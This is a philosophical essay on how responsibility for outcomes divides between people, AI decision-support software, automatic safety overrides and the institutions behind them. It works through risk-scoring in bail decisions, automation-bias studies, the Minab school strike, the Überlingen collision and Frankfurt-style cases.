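Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a man before his trial. Software gives the man a high risk score and recommends keeping him in jail. The judge agrees, and the man loses his job. Weeks later, his lawyer discovers that the software confused him with another man of the same name and counted that man's two convictions for violence.

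On the *input reading*, the recommendation is evidence for the judge, as a thermometer's result is for a doctor, and the mechanism is the judge's own deliberation. On the *part reading*, the software did some of the deliberating. It weighed the man's record against his age, his job and the charge, and reached a conclusion, work the judge would otherwise have had to do.

### When the advice is wrong

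On the input reading, there may have been nothing wrong with the judge's mechanism. She would have released the man if she had known that his record was clean, so she had guidance control when she kept him in jail. If we excuse her, we do so because she reasonably believed something false, as did the nurse who trusted the pump's green mark. We would then ask whether she should have noticed the mistake. She probably should have if one of the convictions dated from when the man was nine.

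If the AI's advice is part of what decides, then confusing the two men is a defect in the mechanism. If the mechanism could not detect that the convictions were someone else's, it could not respond to the best reason for releasing him. Under Todd and Tognazzini's repair, the judge then lacked control over the decision, and we would have to trace responsibility back to whoever chose to decide cases this way.

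But the mechanism might also pass, perhaps because the judge could have opened the court record with one click. If she has taken responsibility for deciding with the software's help, its mistake counts as a mistake in her own reasoning. Saying that the software misled her then excuses her about as much as saying that she misremembered the file. So treating the software as part of what decides doesn't always excuse professionals, and it can be stricter than treating the software's advice as an input.

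### Four possible criteria

To choose between treating AI advice as an input to a person's decision and treating it as part of the deciding mechanism, we could ask whether she can assess the advice independently, whether she would go against it if she had good reason to, whether it gives her facts or a ranking of options, and whether she has time to think.

Advice can be an input to a person's decision even when she has no *independent grounds* for judging it. Someone who can check advice does seem to stand apart from it and judge it, which makes independent grounds a promising test. But if everything we couldn't check for ourselves became part of our deliberation, a blood analyser would be part of a doctor's deliberation, because she can't see how much potassium is in a patient's blood. The analyser's result is only evidence for her, and she has good general reasons to trust the laboratory.

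*Willingness to depart* fits guidance control best, since it concerns what would happen in other situations. A doctor whose thermometer shows 43°C for a cheerful patient will try another thermometer. But people also depart from parts of their own thinking. A chess player may reject a tempting move after studying it for a minute, even though her first impression was part of her deliberation. Willingness to depart is therefore better evidence of how responsive a mechanism is than of where it ends. Complete unwillingness is more informative, because if nothing the judge could read or hear would make her reject the recommendation, her own deliberation has no effect on the decision.

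The distinction between facts and rankings is more relevant, because deliberation is largely a matter of weighing reasons against each other. A thermometer gives a temperature and leaves the weighing to the doctor, while software that ranks treatments has already done some of it. The line isn't sharp, because "high risk" sounds like a fact but depends on someone's decision about how likely an offence must be before the label applies. A friend who tells us which of two jobs to take has also ranked our options, and we can still treat her opinion as one more thing to consider. A ranking replaces a person's deliberation only if that person doesn't weigh the options again.

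Weighing the options again takes time, so a lack of time is good evidence that someone did not weigh them herself. But it doesn't make the software part of the deciding mechanism. An expert may see within two seconds that a recommendation is wrong, and a judge with a free afternoon may sign without reading.

These points suggest that advice is part of the deciding mechanism when the AI system does weighing that the decision requires and the person adopts the result without doing that weighing herself. Otherwise the advice is an input. This rule depends on what happened in the actual sequence, as Fischer's theory does, and it doesn't require the long familiarity that Otto has with his notebook. It also applies to human advisers. If a clerk drafts every ruling and the judge signs them unread, the clerk has done part of the deliberating.

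A judge who is too lazy to read the file doesn't escape blame, even though the worse mechanism she creates may fail the test. She controlled her earlier choice not to read, so tracing applies to her as it did to Dan's drinking. A judge who skims the file is a harder case, because she has done some of the weighing and the rule doesn't specify how much is enough.

### One program, two users

Suppose two judges use the same program. The first reads the whole file, writes down her provisional decision, and only then opens the program's recommendation to see whether she has missed anything. The second decides by telephone at night. He has ninety seconds per case and sees a name, a charge and a recommendation to detain, release with conditions, or release.

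| | Daytime judge | Night judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independent grounds | The full file, including dates of birth | The name and the charge |
| Would depart from the advice | Whenever the file contradicts it | Only if the charge is obviously trivial |
| What the advice supplies | A reason to look at the file again | The choice among three options |
| Time to think | Half an hour | Ninety seconds |
| Role of the software | Input | Part of the mechanism |

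When the software confuses the two men, the daytime judge can notice that the dates of birth don't match, but the night judge can't, and nobody has given him the means to weigh the case himself. A manufacturer may call the program "decision support" in both courts, but that doesn't establish which role the program plays in either.

The order in which the daytime judge reads the file and the recommendation may also matter. If she had seen the recommendation first, she might have read the file as confirming it and sincerely believed that she had weighed everything herself. Her account of how she decided might then be wrong, so experimental evidence would help.

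### What happens when the advice is faulty

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

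| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experimenters controlled which suggestions were wrong, so the result doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2023. But every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided.

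In a 2025 randomised trial, doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically still did worse at diagnostic reasoning when the AI's advice contained errors, even though they were free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT if they wished. Half of the doctors got the advice unaltered, and the others got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 21 points.

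Neither experiment recorded what the participants thought before they saw the advice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, then gave them an AI system's estimate. The advice improved their performance overall, but the researchers measured a 7% rate of automation bias, which they defined as wrong advice overturning an initially correct estimate. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors worse but did not make them more frequent, which is a reason not to treat lack of time as decisive.

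Even if people nearly always follow advice, it may still be an input rather than part of the deciding mechanism. Doctors accept nearly every thermometer reading, and the thermometer is still an input. If software is usually right, a careful person who weighs everything for herself will usually agree with it. Cases where the advice is wrong and the person has evidence against it are more informative, as in the mammography experiment, where the radiologist had the image in front of her.

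Even these cases fit both readings. One radiologist may have studied the image, given the suggestion too much weight as evidence, and reached the wrong grade by her own deliberation. Another may have glanced at the image and copied the suggestion. Both get the same score. Researchers could tell them apart by gradually making the contrary evidence more obvious. If a radiologist follows the suggestion less often as the signs of cancer become clearer, she is still weighing it against what she sees. If she follows it just as often, it has probably replaced her judgement.

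Even the least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade for about one in five of the images with wrong suggestions, so as a group they were responsive enough to depart from bad advice sometimes. That is enough for weak reactivity, so by Fischer and Ravizza's standard most people who follow advice too readily still have guidance control. But a group average can't show whether any one person had it, because guidance control concerns the mechanism behind a particular decision. The difference between experienced and inexperienced radiologists fits the idea that the same advice can play different roles for different users, but even the experienced ones were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

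### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan attacks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with its help.

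The UN mission, which has published the fullest official findings, concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission considered the failure to confirm that the building was a military objective more than negligence because the United States knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department reject them.

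The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late November. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Our evidence about Maven's role comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg. Military records still listed the school's site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records,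 though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

In March, former military officials and others told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base had probably been on a list of targets that people had compiled over decades. They blamed the analysts who missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. Their account differs in emphasis from Bloomberg's but is compatible with it, since Maven could have given a high priority to a target that people had already put on the list.

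Retired General David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. That may well be true, but it doesn't help us choose between the two readings, because a human makes the final decision under both, as the night judge does every ninety seconds.

It helps more to separate the facts from the ranking. The judge's software confused two men by itself, whereas the false label on the school was already in the military's records. Maven seems to have contributed the ranking. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets. If officers adopted its priorities without weighing them again, Maven did part of the deliberating. But people who ranked the same records by hand might also have put a Revolutionary Guard base near the top. So Maven could have been part of what decided without being the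 source of the error, which would be consistent with Palantir's denial.

If some users did expect Maven to catch outdated records, they believed a check had taken place that no person or program had carried out, and neither reading quite describes that failure. The process needed such a check to respond to the fact that the building was a school. The information was available, since the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst had also noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Albergotti's sources said that people would normally review targets again in the last day or two before a strike. It is not publicly known whether anyone had enough time to do this for the school and did it properly.

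*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes a different failure. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. People who understood an alert and ignored it recognised a reason to check and failed to act on it, rather than trusting a machine too much. Matilda failed in the same way when she kept dancing, and Fischer and Ravizza would generally hold such people responsible. People who sincerely believed that Maven had done the checking may instead be excused by that belief, unless they should have known better.

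Both accounts could be true of different people. An official quoted by KEYT, a local broadcaster, said the failures went back years and involved several layers, so it would be premature to blame whoever gave the last approval. To apply the rule to any of these officers, we would need to know what Maven showed them about the site and how long they looked at it. It would also help to know how often they rejected Maven's recommendations that day, and why.

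## Is an automatic safety override part of the mechanism or outside it?

Software like Maven affects a decision by giving people information beforehand. A safety override may never affect the decision, because it does nothing unless the operator is about to cause an accident. Emergency braking stops a car when a collision looks imminent. Flight-envelope protection keeps an airliner from banking or climbing too steeply, however hard the pilot pulls. Ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on its F-16 fighters, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and pulls up if a crash is imminent.

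Automatic safety overrides resemble Black, who would have made Jones shoot Smith but never had to. *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (Fischer 2012) gives Black's role to a computer that monitors Jones's brain and would make him vote for Obama if he showed any inclination to vote for Romney. If safety overrides are like this computer, we should leave them out when we test the operator's mechanism.

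| Intervener | What sets it off | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A sign that Jones is about to decide the wrong way | Make Jones decide to shoot |
| Emergency braking | An obstacle ahead and too little braking | Apply the brakes |
| Flight-envelope protection | A command that would exceed a limit | Hold the aircraft at the limit |
| Ground-collision avoidance | A predicted path into the ground | Level the wings and pull up |

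Black would change Jones's decision, while the safety systems would change only what the vehicle does. On Fischer and Ravizza's two-stage account, Black would interfere with the inner stage and the overrides with the outer one. In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Cohen explains Kadri Vihvelin's related distinction between a "preemptor", who reacts to an early sign before the person has begun to do anything, and a "bodyguard", who waits until the person starts to act. Safety overrides react no earlier than a bodyguard would, so they may stop a pilot from crashing but can't stop her from trying to.

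The computers that provide flight-envelope protection are also never completely idle. On an Airbus airliner, they translate every movement of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces. When a pilot makes a gentle turn, she still acts through the computers, but their limits don't intervene, so we can leave the limits out of the actual sequence while keeping the computers in it.

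### Idle, active or relied on

Suppose a driver brakes when she sees a man step off the kerb. If she hadn't, her car would have braked automatically. She has guidance control of her braking because it came from her own judgement and the override played no part. If we leave the override out of the mechanism, she also has guidance control of the man's escape, since without the override he would have been hurt if she hadn't braked. Fischer reaches the same verdict about a driver who turns right in a dual-control car when an instructor would have made the car turn right if the driver hadn't.

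Now suppose the driver doesn't notice the man and the car brakes by itself. The stop doesn't come from her reasoning, so under the operator boundary she has no guidance control of it, though she may be responsible for not looking. She deserves no credit if the man is saved. Nor is she to blame for the braking if the system has mistaken a shadow for a man and a cyclist runs into the back of her car. (MCAS, the software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, acted in this way and did not merely stand by.)

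The driver might still own the mechanism if she understands the override and accepts responsibility for driving with it, as the woman with the anti-akrasia chip did. But unlike the chip, which carried out the woman's own judgement, the brakes don't carry out any judgement of the driver's. If we draw the mechanism's boundary around both operator and machine, we would test the driver and the override together, including whether they could distinguish a man from a shadow.

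In a third case, the driver types a message because she expects the car to brake for anyone who steps out. Nobody steps out, so the override stays idle. But her belief about the override helps to explain why she looked away, whereas Jones knew nothing about Black. She relies on the override to watch the road, so it seems right to include it in the mechanism, much as we included the software that did the night judge's weighing for him. How well the mechanism responds to pedestrians then depends on how well the override responds to them.

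She does have guidance control of her decision to type. If a man in dark clothes steps out and the override fails to detect him, responsibility for his injuries traces back to that decision, provided she could reasonably have foreseen that such systems sometimes fail to detect people.

### Jillian and the hidden device

So far we have counted an idle override as part of the mechanism only if the operator relies on it. Levy argues in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* that we have no principled reason to ignore an intervener just because it is idle. In his best-known example, Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a phobia of deep water, and she doesn't know that it is strong enough to make her panic and turn back. Unknown to her, a neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain and would use it to calm her if she decided to rescue the child. She doesn't try, and the child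 drowns.

Jillian seems responsible for failing to save the child, because she would have succeeded if she had tried. Without the surgeon, she would have been responsible at most for not trying. Levy concludes that the surgeon's mere presence gives her a capacity that responsibility requires. If an intervener who does nothing can give someone such a capacity, another may take one away, so we can't assume that Jones keeps his when Black is standing by. Levy suspects we ignore Black because of an "internalist" prejudice that the mind and its mechanisms lie entirely inside the skull.

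Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna reply that an intervener changes a person's capacities only by intervening. On their view, Jillian gains no capacity while the surgeon is idle. Levy answers that a capacity is a disposition, and that inactive features of a person's surroundings can help make up a disposition. Cova offers a compromise in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*. If Jillian carried a potion that could suppress her phobia, she would have the *possibility* of saving the child but would not gain the *ability* until she drank it. The surgeon may likewise give her only the possibility.

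Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, accept that Jillian gains the capacity to save the child but deny that it is the kind of capacity Levy's argument needs. Some capacities matter only in particular circumstances, as the ability to swim does when someone is drowning. Others, such as the capacity to respond to reasons, are necessary for any responsibility. Jillian has this second kind with or without the surgeon. If she walked on and robbed an old woman, we would hold her responsible, and her fear of water would be no excuse.

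They explain the difference by separating general capacities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general capacity to serve but not the specific capacity. An intervener who stands by without acting can easily change what someone is able to do in a particular situation, but usually doesn't change her general capacities, just as packing material stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile. Since responsiveness to reasons is a general capacity, Jones can keep it even though Black is ready to intervene. This explanation applies to glasses as well as minds, so it doesn't depend on an unsupported assumption about where the mind ends.

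Their defence of Frankfurt creates a problem for Fischer, though. To make a fair comparison with Jillian's case, they imagine a version in which she has no phobia but an intervener would have stopped her from deciding to save the child. They think she is then not responsible for failing to save the child. Fischer holds that a man in almost the same position is responsible, because the intervener plays no part in what he does.

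Haji and McKenna's reply is the least convincing one for real overrides. Suppose a man with slow reactions refuses to drive an injured neighbour to hospital at night. He could fairly say that driving would be too dangerous in an old car, but this excuse is much weaker in a car with reliable emergency braking, even if the system has never had to brake. The system changes what he is responsible for even if, as Haji and McKenna could say, it has given him only an opportunity.

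Cova and Naar have the stronger argument about reasons, since the override does not affect the man's capacity to see why he should help. But one of their concessions makes Levy's point stronger for real overrides than for Black. They imagine Mary, who can't swim but always wears a magic necklace that would let her swim like a champion. Because the necklace is a normal part of her life, they are inclined to say she has the general power to swim. Manufacturers build overrides into vehicles permanently, so by the same reasoning an override can change what a vehicle's operator is generally able to do.

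An override can also take abilities away. In Cohen's example, Julie stands at the edge of a cliff, across from an injured camper stranded on the opposite cliff. She knows that Black would make a bridge appear if she were about to step off, so she is able to help. In a second version, there is already a bridge but Black would remove it, so she is unable to help. Cohen sees no reason why idle interveners should be able to give people abilities but not remove them. Similarly, flight-envelope protection lets a pilot pull hard without stalling but may prevent a sharper turn that she needs.

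### Sharks and penned-in sharks

If an override would have prevented someone from avoiding an accident, we have to decide whether it excuses her. In Fischer and Ravizza's example "Sharks", John does not try to save a drowning child, and they excuse him because sharks would have stopped him. In "Penned-In Sharks", the sharks are in a pen, but a man who wants the child to drown would release them if John jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza hold that John *is* responsible for failing to save the child in this case.

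They get this result by setting aside triggering events that did not occur, such as the release of the sharks. If we ignore the release, John reaches the child. In the case where the sharks were already free in the water, we leave them there.

Carl Ginet objected that John has no more control over saving the child in one case than in the other, and that Fischer and Ravizza can't apply their rule consistently. The sharks would attack if they sensed John, just as they would if the man opened the pen, so their sensing him also looks like a triggering event. In a footnote to their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza say that it isn't one, because John's jump would come first and lead to it. But as Swenson (2016) points out in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, the man would also see John only after John had jumped, so we have to set aside both events or neither.

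Fischer left the definition of a triggering event to future work and defended the verdict by comparing the case with others. If an intervener would have given John an irresistible urge to walk on, Fischer would ignore the intervener and hold John responsible. He thinks we should treat an idle intervener in the water the same way as an idle intervener in the brain. Ginet would reject both verdicts because he believes people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, argues that the reasons to accept this principle are weak, even if arguments like Frankfurt's don't defeat it. But the two shark cases are hard to tell apart even without the principle.

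Fischer later changed his mind. According to Cyr's *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, Fischer held in 2017 that a person is responsible for a "complex" omission, such as failing to feed a child, only if they were able to do what they omitted. An omission is complex if it involves more than the position of one's own body. This view implies that John is not responsible for failing to save the child in either case, as Ginet had concluded.

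### When the brakes would have blocked an escape

Suppose a driver has stopped halfway across a junction when a motorcyclist comes round the bend. He could pull forward out of her way, but he dislikes motorcyclists and stays where he is. She hits his car and breaks her arm. Investigators later discover that if he had tried to pull forward, the emergency braking would have mistaken a bollard for an obstacle in his path and held the car there.

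He is clearly responsible for not trying to move. To find out whether he is also responsible for failing to get out of the way, we imagine him pressing the accelerator. If we set the automatic braking aside, the car moves and he is responsible. But pressing the accelerator would trigger the braking, just as John's jump would lead the sharks to sense him. By the reasoning in Fischer and Ravizza's footnote, we must leave the braking in, so he is not responsible for failing to get out of the way.

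Jeremy Byrd proposes setting aside only the choices of rational agents. This also means that we don't set aside the braking, because software that mistakes a bollard for an obstacle doesn't make such a choice. But suppose instead that an employee of the manufacturer was watching through the car's camera and would have pressed a remote brake. Under Byrd's proposal, we ignore the employee, so the driver becomes responsible for failing to move. It is hard to see why he should be responsible for more because a person, rather than a program, would have stopped him.

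Randolph Clarke proposes that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if he would have been able to do it had he intended to. This condition gives the same answer for the program and the employee.

| View | If software would have braked | If an employee would have braked |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd's proposal | Not responsible | Responsible |
| Clarke's condition | Not responsible | Not responsible |
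| Fischer's 2017 view | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Cyr's view | Responsible | Responsible |

The verdicts are about the driver's failure to get out of the way. Cyr would accept that John is responsible in both shark cases, so that actions and omissions have the same requirements. Cyr also reports that people's intuitions about "Sharks" are quite mixed. Swenson objects that Clarke's condition demands more for omissions than for actions. Someone who votes for one candidate thereby refrains from voting for the other, and it would be odd if he were responsible for the vote but not for refraining. Under Clarke's condition, the driver could similarly be responsible for keeping his car in the way but not for failing to move it. This is a real problem, but Clarke's condition still seems the best of these for overrides, because it depends on whether the car would have moved, regardless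 of who or what would have stopped it.

The driver is just as callous whichever view we take. Fischer says that an idle intervener can't affect whether a person is responsible *at all*, though it can affect what he is responsible *for*. He would also accept that people who disagree about what the driver is responsible for may still agree on how much to blame him, though the difference matters more to whoever has to pay for the broken arm.

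### How real overrides differ from Black

Black works in secret and never fails, whereas drivers and pilots usually know about their overrides and may rely on them. That reliance makes an override part of the actual sequence even if it stays idle. Engineers also choose how an override behaves. They made ground-collision avoidance wait until the last moment so that it wouldn't interfere with pilots who were flying low on purpose. Even on a flight where the system does nothing, that choice really happened, so we can't set it aside as a triggering event that never occurred.

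Real overrides also fail, and if emergency braking misses one pedestrian in twenty, a driver who brakes for a man in the road could have hit him. She had an alternative, so we don't need Frankfurt's argument to explain how she can be responsible without one. Many overrides let the operator overrule them, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. An operator who understands the system and has time to overrule it may be responsible for letting it act.

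Either an override or the person who contradicts it may be wrong. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a system that detects a possible collision and issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS doesn't move the controls, so it works only if the pilots follow its instructions.

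Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published the official findings in 2004. One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. He noticed late that the two aircraft were at the same height on crossing paths, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb and the Boeing's issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands.

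The investigators named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure a safe distance, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the order from TCAS. The investigators also found that the rules about TCAS from regulators, the manufacturer and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the air traffic control company had tolerated only one controller working during quiet nights.

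TCAS gave the Tupolev crew a reason to climb, and the controller gave them a reason to descend. TCAS did not displace the crew's own reasoning, as Black would have displaced Jones's. The co-pilot's remark suggests that they could recognise the reason to climb. Their ability to recognise it as the stronger reason depended largely on what they had learned about which order took priority, and the rules did not settle this clearly. It is therefore too simple to say that they ignored a good reason.

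We can't assess the Tupolev crew by leaving TCAS out, either. Without it, the Boeing would presumably have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. TCAS gave the Boeing's crew a correct order, but that order made the Tupolev crew's obedience to the controller fatal. Black's intervention would have affected only Jones, whereas TCAS coordinates two crews, and its orders are safe only if neither crew does the opposite of what it is told.

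In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets international flight rules, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. A pilot who now climbs at once on a TCAS instruction, without weighing it against the controller's, lets TCAS determine her response. By the rule we used for AI advice, TCAS is then part of the deciding mechanism, even though she still moves the controls. If she has trained with TCAS and accepts the requirement to follow it, she also has a better claim to own this mechanism than the Tupolev's crew would have had.

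## Are designers and institutions part of the mechanism or part of its history?

The Tupolev's crew had to choose between two orders, and the people who wrote unclear rules about TCAS had made that choice harder. The rule writers took no action on the night of the collision. We could still count them as part of the mechanism, using the organisational boundary, or say they shaped it beforehand and belong to its history.

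Designers and institutions can be part of a machine's history or part of the mechanism that guides it now. Similarly, someone who taught a woman to drive ten years ago is part of the history of how she drives, but if he is sitting next to her and telling her when to turn, he is part of how she is driving now.

### What changes if a designer is a part

Fischer and Ravizza test responsiveness on the mechanism that operates when the person acts. They account for the past separately, through ownership and tracing. In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they call moral responsibility "an essentially historical notion". Placing a designer in a mechanism's history therefore doesn't excuse her, but it does change what we test for responsiveness.

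Suppose a driverless minibus's route goes through an underpass that floods in heavy rain, and its software treats deep water as a wet road. One evening the bus drives into the flooded underpass and a passenger drowns. If the designer is part of the mechanism, we hold her way of working fixed and ask whether she would have written different software had she known about the underpass. She probably would have, so her good judgement counts towards the mechanism being responsive to reasons, even though the bus could not use that judgement that evening.

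If the designer is part of the mechanism's history, we hold the software fixed when we test the bus. The bus then fails, because no depth of water would have made it stop. We separately test her earlier decision to release the software, using the reasons she had at the time. We may also ask whether she hid the fault from the bus company, since the company can't own a mechanism on the basis of false evidence about it.

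Tracing the death to the designer's decision requires that she could have foreseen it under some description. Fischer and Tognazzini accept a broad description for Jeff the jerk, but it still includes the trait that caused the harm. By the same standard, the designer must have been able to foresee that software that could not detect deep water would someday endanger someone. Knowing that all software has faults would not be enough.

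### Institutions that act while the system runs

Calvert argues that some designers and institutions control a system during operation as well as before its release. They do this partly through what he calls *explicit distal updating*, in which people at some distance from a system deliberately change it, or change what its operators do, after seeing how it performs. For example, a maker might send new software to cars already on the road, or a regulator might order new training for drivers. Calvert places remote supervisors on the border between near and distant control because they may be far away but can still directly change what the system does.

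There is a good argument for including some institutions in the mechanism. If a supervisor in the maker's control room watches the minibus and would stop it for a child, we can't describe how the minibus responds to children without mentioning her. If we include a camera because it affects the minibus's next movement, it would be odd to exclude a supervisor who affects it in the same way.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, show the limit of this argument. If a crew must radio headquarters for approval before each strike, the officers who answer are part of what decides. If headquarters wrote the rules last year and the crew applies them from memory, the rules still guide the decision, but the people who wrote them take no part in it. Similarly, the minibus's software runs that evening while the woman who wrote it is asleep. What a designer made can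 be part of the mechanism even though the designer belongs to its history. There is then much less reason to include designers, because we can account for everything they contributed to the evening without counting them.

The same distinction matters in a dispute about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's view that such weapons can remain under control with nobody involved in the attack itself, if commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launch. They agree that a controller needn't be close to the effects in time or space, but they doubt that commanders can currently do everything necessary, including judging whether the weapon can obey the law in a particular area, whether an enemy could take over its software, and whether their staff could switch it off at once. The first two judgements are made before launch, so only the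 power to switch the weapon off could keep the staff in the mechanism afterwards.

### A mechanism without a limit

Calvert's framework extends from the machine and its user to designers, regulators, government and finally society. This is a reasonable list of people who can improve a system, but as a list of the mechanism's parts it has no obvious end. The same reasoning that includes designers could also include their teachers, or the voters who elected the council that bought the bus.

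A mechanism this wide would almost always pass, since weak reactivity requires it to react to the reason in only one possible situation. If a newspaper had shown the buses driving into water, the public would have complained and the council would have withdrawn them. The same is true of almost any machine in a country with newspapers and elections. Todd and Tognazzini's repair wouldn't help much, because somebody in a whole society can usually recognise the reason that mattered.

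Including everyone in the mechanism would also make the theory give the wrong result for individuals. If Dan's decision to get drunk were part of the mechanism that produced his collision with the pedestrian, that mechanism would include his sober capacity to respond to reasons, and we would have to say that he had guidance control at the moment of impact. Fischer and Ravizza need to distinguish the mechanism from its history to avoid this conclusion.

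### Could the institution have responded in time?

One possible limit is time. On this view, an institution is part of the mechanism behind an outcome only if it can learn of a reason against that outcome and then change what the system does before the outcome occurs.

Suppose the minibus's camera first shows the water 40 seconds before the bus drives into it. One maker has a supervisor who watches the pictures live and can stop the bus in ten seconds. Another collects fault reports and sends out corrected software three weeks later. A third has gone out of business, and nobody can change its software.

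| Time the maker needs to correct the fault | Role in the bus entering the water | Role in the buses staying in service |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Part | Part |
| Three weeks | History | Part |
| Never | History | History |

The first maker is part of the mechanism even if its supervisor is looking at another bus, since we can still ask how reliably she notices danger. The third maker finished its work long ago, and we can judge only its earlier decisions, such as selling buses that nobody could correct.

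The second maker is harder to place. Suppose a bus of the same model drove into water in March, the maker heard about it, and the passenger drowned in June. The maker had too little time to respond to the water in the underpass, but it had three months to respond to the news that its buses couldn't recognise water. The water was a reason to stop this bus, while the March report was a reason to repair the fleet or take it off the road. So the maker is part of the history of how the bus entered the water, but it is also part of the mechanism that kept the buses in service. If people at the company read the report and ignored it, responsibility for the death can trace back to them.

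The limit also changes the result for the automated pump. If the maker's correction of the display belongs to the history of the night's dose, the score under the organisational boundary falls from seven out of ten to five.

No fixed number of seconds or days could serve as the limit on how long a person's response can take if she is to count as part of the mechanism. *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a vehicle on Mars that follows the intentions of a driver on Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes. A picture of a crater has to reach Earth before she can respond, so she needs nearly half an hour to steer away from it. She can be part of the mechanism if the crater is an hour away, but not if it is five minutes away.

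A maker can still be responsible if it is slow or never watches its buses at all, because choosing not to watch is also an action, and we can test the mechanism behind it. A maker that foresaw the danger and could have afforded a control room may be more to blame than one whose supervisor missed something.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes another possible limit, that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. This is a sensible rule about blame, since a supervisor who has to watch sixty buses at once deserves less of it than one who watches two. But we can't use it to decide what the mechanism contains, because the overworked supervisor is still part of the mechanism, and so is the camera, which has no authority.

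### Near and distant reasons

The difference between the water and the March report is an example of a more general distinction in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who place reasons on a scale by how closely those reasons influence what a system does. A driver's intention to brake now is *proximal*. Her plan to get home safely is more *distal* because it is broader and covers a longer time, and the laws and values of her society are more distal still. One movement can serve several reasons. For example, a driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home and to be in bed early.

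They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car would have slowed if the driver had braked, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But it failed to serve his distal reason of arriving alive. It could not avoid the lorry, and it had not slowed down and pulled over when he did not react to its requests to stay alert. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes a system respond better to people's plans.

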